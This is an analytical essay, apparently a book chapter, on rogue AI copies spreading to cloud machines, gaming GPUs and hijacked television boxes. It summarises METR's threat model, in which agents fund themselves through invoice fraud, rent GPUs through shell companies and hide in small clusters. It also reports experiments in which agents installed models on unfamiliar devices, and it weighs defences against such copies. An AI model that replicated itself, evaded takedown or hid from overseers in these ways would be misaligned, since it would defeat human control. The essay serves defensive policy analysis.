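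He does identify a short period when action is most useful. A capable AI that has just escaped still depends on machines that others can identify and has not yet built up spare copies. Provider takedowns and treaty deadlines of a few days are best suited to this period. Once many modest copies have spread across cloud services and personal devices, finding them all is difficult, even though each may be easy to stop.

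Countries would also have to agree on when to lift containment. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting it too early undoes the progress made, because an AI may have left dormant copies behind. A copy on a suspended cloud machine is still on the disk and may start again as soon as the account reopens. If Finland finishes its search and reopens accounts while India is still looking, a surviving copy in India could spread back to Finland.

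## Replication on hardware that no provider controls

Even perfect cross-border takedowns would reach only the machines that companies rent out. A home gaming computer has no compute provider, and its owner or an intruder can run any model that fits in its memory.

### Fitting a model into a home computer

The memory a model's weights take up, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At the common 16 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model from the Palisade experiment needs 54 gigabytes, more than any ordinary gaming graphics card has. Engineers often shrink models through quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one card.

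| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | A cheap single-board computer |
| 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | A graphics card with 8 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A graphics card with 16 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | Three cards with 24 GB each |
| 500 billion | 1,000 GB | 250 GB | Eleven cards with 24 GB each |

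These are minimum figures. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a 4-bit model with 1 billion parameters that took up 768 megabytes instead of 500, probably because some parts were stored more precisely. An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can take up several gigabytes in a long task. Quantisation usually makes a model slightly worse, so the 4-bit version might not match the success rate that Palisade measured.

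There are plenty of suitable machines. Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, estimated that about 35 million desktop graphics cards were sold in 2024, though many have less than 16 gigabytes of memory. METR estimated the same year that gaming GPUs made up about 10% of the computing power available for running models. That share has probably fallen since, because data centre operators have been buying AI chips so quickly.

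The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But the leading open-weight models are generally far too large for a home computer, so a copy running on a single gaming card would lag further behind.

People rent out their own GPUs on marketplaces such as Vast.ai, and Akash matches owners and renters through a blockchain. A company that runs a marketplace can check its customers and end a rental like any other provider. If the matching happens through software that no company runs, a regulator would have to deal with each owner separately, and an owner may not want to know what a renter is running.

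### METR's estimate of 2024

In November 2024, METR published the first full estimate of how far uncontrolled copies might get. In its threat model, AI agents earn money, for instance by tricking companies into paying false invoices, and spend it on computing power. They could buy gaming GPUs or rent GPUs through shell companies, which METR thought would probably get past basic identity checks. To avoid being shut down, they would spread over many small, hidden clusters. After talking to experts, METR concluded that agents that used known anonymity techniques competently could probably hide most of these clusters.

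METR found no decisive barrier to such a population reaching computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, which it counted as large. Renting that much at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $175 million a year. METR calculated that agents that captured 5% of the market for business email scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

"No decisive barrier" means that METR found no step that would clearly stop the agents, not that they would probably get through every step. Several moderate obstacles in a row can be as effective as one large one. METR's researchers also disagreed about how much a population like this would add to the risk of large-scale harm, since criminals and hostile governments could use the same models with more money and better hardware. METR then gave the threat lower priority than others, such as AI speeding up AI research.

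Two years later, Palisade's break-in tests and METR's own study of rogue deployments suggest that the agents are much less hypothetical. The comparison with human criminals still holds, because criminals have the newer models too.

METR also assumed that copies would want GPUs. In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic asked whether they could manage without them.

### Fifteen television boxes

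Zhou and Freeman studied replication on internet-of-things devices, cheap connected gadgets found in many homes. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), they divide replication into four stages: finding a device, taking control of it, getting a model to run on it, and spreading from there. Other researchers had already tested how well AI systems break into machines, so the new evidence is mostly about the third stage. That stage is harder than it sounds because an agent has to choose software that suits a machine it has never seen and then fix any errors.

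The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model into pieces and gave each box two of its layers. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. They are slow partly because each box has to wait for the one before it, as 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) explains, so most of them are idle most of the time.

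In the other tests, an agent installed the model. The table lists the model that did the installing separately from the model that then ran on the device.

| Test | Who or what did the work | Model that ran on the device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Ran across 15 boxes |
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Worked on 8 of 9 types |
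| Simplified chain | GLM-5.2, a much larger model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Reached all 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

The nine types of hardware ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small board for hobbyists, to Macs and a computer with an RTX 4090, a high-end Nvidia gaming card. A 9-billion-parameter model that can figure out eight of nine unfamiliar devices has a real advantage over an ordinary worm, and is small enough to run on a modest graphics card.

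In a related test, each new instance of the Qwen model inherited its predecessor's code and notes. Its success rate at getting a model running rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without further training. The researchers also let the small model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, which made no measurable difference. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the small model couldn't work out what to ask. If that is typical, a model company would hardly slow a small copy down by cutting off its access to the company's best models.

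The last test combined the stages on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four trials and seven in the fifth, so 39 of 40 installations worked. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

### How much of this is replication

No model in these tests copied itself from one television box to another. GLM-5.2 can complete the chain but is too large for the devices. Gemma fits on the boxes, but people put it there. GLM-5.2 left Llama on each machine, an older and weaker model that could not have continued the chain by itself. Palisade's closed models did something similar when they installed a Qwen model.

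Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, made this criticism more sharply. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline suggested. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, and that the researchers had told the agents to spread and left the target machines open to anyone who connected.

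Kurtzer is right about the design, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge its limits. Saxton reports that they treat the results on the eight machines as an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Leaving the machines open to entry was a reasonable way to study installation separately, but it means that the result of 39 out of 40 doesn't measure how many real devices a copy could enter. The instruction to spread matters less, because someone who releases a worm will also tell it to spread.

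Three of the study's best-known figures are calculations or forecasts, including the time a copy would need to reproduce. The researchers combined the speed of the real boxes with the amount of computing an installation takes to estimate 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the larger Gemma model, they estimated 71 to 150 hours, according to the security company Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026).

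If each Gemma copy made another every 71 to 150 hours and nobody removed any, the population would double every two to four days in the earlier growth model, a little faster than the five days assumed there. But copies would also lose time looking for devices and recovering from failures, and each new one would need 15 captured boxes. Zhou and Freeman say only that the doubling time may be a matter of days.

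Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, had more than 2 million at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, a network that size would run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the computing power of roughly 40 H100s. 量子位 gives the combined output as 80,000 tokens a second. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be about 52,000, so the estimate seems to be based on somewhat better performance than the boxes achieved.

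Open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, about the most the researchers think such devices could run between them, are forecast to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The forecast extends a trend in which small models have gained 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The trend may well continue, but a model that equals GLM-5.2 on a general index could still be worse at long installation jobs, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Even if the forecast is exactly right, a small model would by then have passed only a test with the security barriers removed. Zhou and Freeman expect that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

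### Slow copies without an off switch

Forty H100s cost about $80 an hour to rent, or $700,000 a year. A small start-up can afford that, and it would get its answers in seconds instead of hours. Matching METR's marker of 10,000 H100s would take about 500 million television boxes, 250 times the size of Kimwolf. Copies running on household gadgets would therefore have far less computing power than almost anyone who uses AI legitimately, including the people defending against them.

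Small models also make basic mistakes. Saxton gave his 1-billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three household devices it was allowed to control, and it switched on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The models in Anthropic's tests were larger and better, but a copy can't make many errors like that if it has to survive for months among unfamiliar devices.

Gaming computers are a more serious possibility. An H100 is equivalent to roughly three to six RTX 4090s, based on Nvidia's specifications, so 30,000 to 60,000 of those cards would reach METR's marker. That is less than 0.2% of the graphics cards sold in a year. A copy would still have to get into all those computers without their owners noticing the noise, the heat or the slower games.

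A weak population could still do damage. At the measured speed, the 133,000 copies could write about 15 million 300-token messages a day, enough for a large fraud campaign with a different message for each victim. The same hijacked boxes could also flood websites with traffic, as such networks already do without AI.

The stronger argument for worrying is that nobody could switch off all the copies at once. Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down, while small models run wherever anyone puts them. Someone would have to clean the television boxes one by one, and most of their owners don't know how.

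Such a population might also become more capable over time. Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could download weights from a public site instead of carrying them. Such a worm could presumably also replace its model whenever someone published a better one that fit on the same hardware. A population that is a nuisance in 2026 might therefore be more dangerous in 2028, even without new hardware.

Copies on household devices seem to pose little danger now, but it still seems unwise to leave them there. Their slowness is the best reason for optimism, because it gives defenders days to act, whereas the Palisade chain would have given them less than an hour.

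### Cleaning up devices and networks

The cheapest remedy is to make devices harder to break into, which would be worth doing even if AI did not exist. Britain has banned default passwords on connected devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates from December 2027. Such rules work slowly because they mostly apply to new products. Makers of off-brand television boxes are also the least likely to follow them, so regulators may get further by requiring online shops to stop selling the worst devices.

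Internet companies could act on the devices already in people's homes. Zhou and Freeman take their goal from epidemiology. They aim for each copy to produce, on average, fewer than one successor before someone removes it. Copies in the growth example die out under the same condition.

爱范儿 cites research on ordinary infections in which 92% were gone within 14 days when network operators restricted infected customers' internet access and told them to clean up, compared with 74% without a notice. If infections disappear at a steady rate, the average infection lasts about 5.5 days with the notice and 10.4 days without it. If a copy produces a successor every 7.2 days, as in that example, it would leave an average of 0.8 successors with the notice and 1.4 without.

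On those numbers, a letter from an internet company is enough to turn a growing population into a shrinking one. That is encouraging, but the margin is small. If copies doubled every two days instead of five, each would make a successor every 2.9 days and the population would grow with or without the letter. The 14 days also don't start until the operator notices the infection. Restricting the connection helps more than the averages suggest, though, because a confined copy can't easily spread beyond the home it is in.

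The hard part may be noticing the replication. A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film, and television boxes are meant to download films, so operators may not spot the transfer as easily as the Chinese reports on the study suggest. A box that uploads 4.5 gigabytes to a stranger's house is much more suspicious, and so is one that exchanges small amounts of data with 14 others all night. But an operator couldn't see that exchange if all the boxes were in one building.

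Red Code also recommends honeypots, decoy devices that defenders leave exposed to attract attacks. A honeypot could give early warning of a worm and provide a sample of it. Since an AI worm may write a new attack for each device, the sample would be less useful for recognising the next attack than a sample of ordinary malware would be.

### Chips and their buyers

For GPUs in private hands, some researchers propose controls inside the chip. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. A chip could also require a licence that expires every few weeks, and stop working if nobody renews it.

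An expiring licence would give self-hosted GPUs the off switch they lack, but only on future chips, and people keep graphics cards for many years. Most proposals concern data-centre chips. Extending them to gaming cards would put a remote kill switch in tens of millions of home computers, and governments and hackers could be tempted to use it. European governments already dislike the foreign kill switches they have. Barnett and colleagues rated the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as not ready at all.

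Tracking sales is easier. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a register of buyers could be about as detailed as one for aircraft. It would make the hidden clusters METR describes harder to build, since a shell company that bought thousands of GPUs with no obvious business would stand out. Covering gaming cards would mean registering millions of ordinary consumers. A register also wouldn't help when a copy has broken into someone's computer, because it only identifies the buyer. Identity checks have the same weakness when cloud accounts are hijacked.

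Both measures therefore work best against copies that acquire a lot of powerful hardware. They do almost nothing about the television boxes, whose processors are ordinary and cost a few dollars.

### Withholding weights

A government that can't police private hardware could still limit the release of model weights. For example, it could require developers to test whether a model can replicate itself before they publish its weights, and to withhold them if it can.

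A rule restricting the release of weights would partly undo the strategy's original concession to leave training unregulated. The rule doesn't regulate training directly, and companies could still sell access to their models. But it would in effect ban the product of a developer whose business is publishing weights, giving that developer a strong reason to train the model differently.

The rule would also have to cover small models, which is awkward because regulators have usually concentrated on the largest ones, since these are few and expensive to train. Anthropic's forecast is about models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which many more developers can afford to train or modify. A test before release could miss a model that narrowly fails to replicate itself but succeeds after a hobbyist trains it a little further.

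No single country could enforce the rule. Z.ai and Alibaba, whose models did the installing in Anthropic's tests, are Chinese companies. If only the United States restricted releases, copies would run on Chinese models. Anthropic also has an interest here, since it sells access to closed models and its study is a warning about open ones. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason for other laboratories to repeat them.

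A permanent ban on releasing models like GLM-5.2 would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the same model that completed the chain in Anthropic's test, to investigate its break-in. Defenders who obey the law would lose such models, while everyone else would still have the copies already in circulation.

A delay seems easier to defend than a ban. If developers waited six months before publishing small models that pass a replication test, internet companies and device makers could use that time to prepare for something they could already study. If the trend that Zhou and Freeman use continues, downloadable small models would be about seven points lower on the capabilities index at any given time. The delay would not affect weights that are already public.

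### Last resorts

If copies spread anyway and proved dangerous, governments would have few good options. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by RAND in November 2025, Michael Vermeer examined three extreme ones: shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He found that all three might fail, and that the first two would do enormous harm to people whether or not they worked.

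An internet shutdown is the mildest of these measures, but it would still be very hard to carry out, because thousands of separate networks in nearly every country would have to disconnect at the same time. It would stop a model split between computers in different homes, but a copy on a single gaming card would keep running and could spread again when the connection came back. During the shutdown, the card's owner couldn't download the update that would remove the copy.
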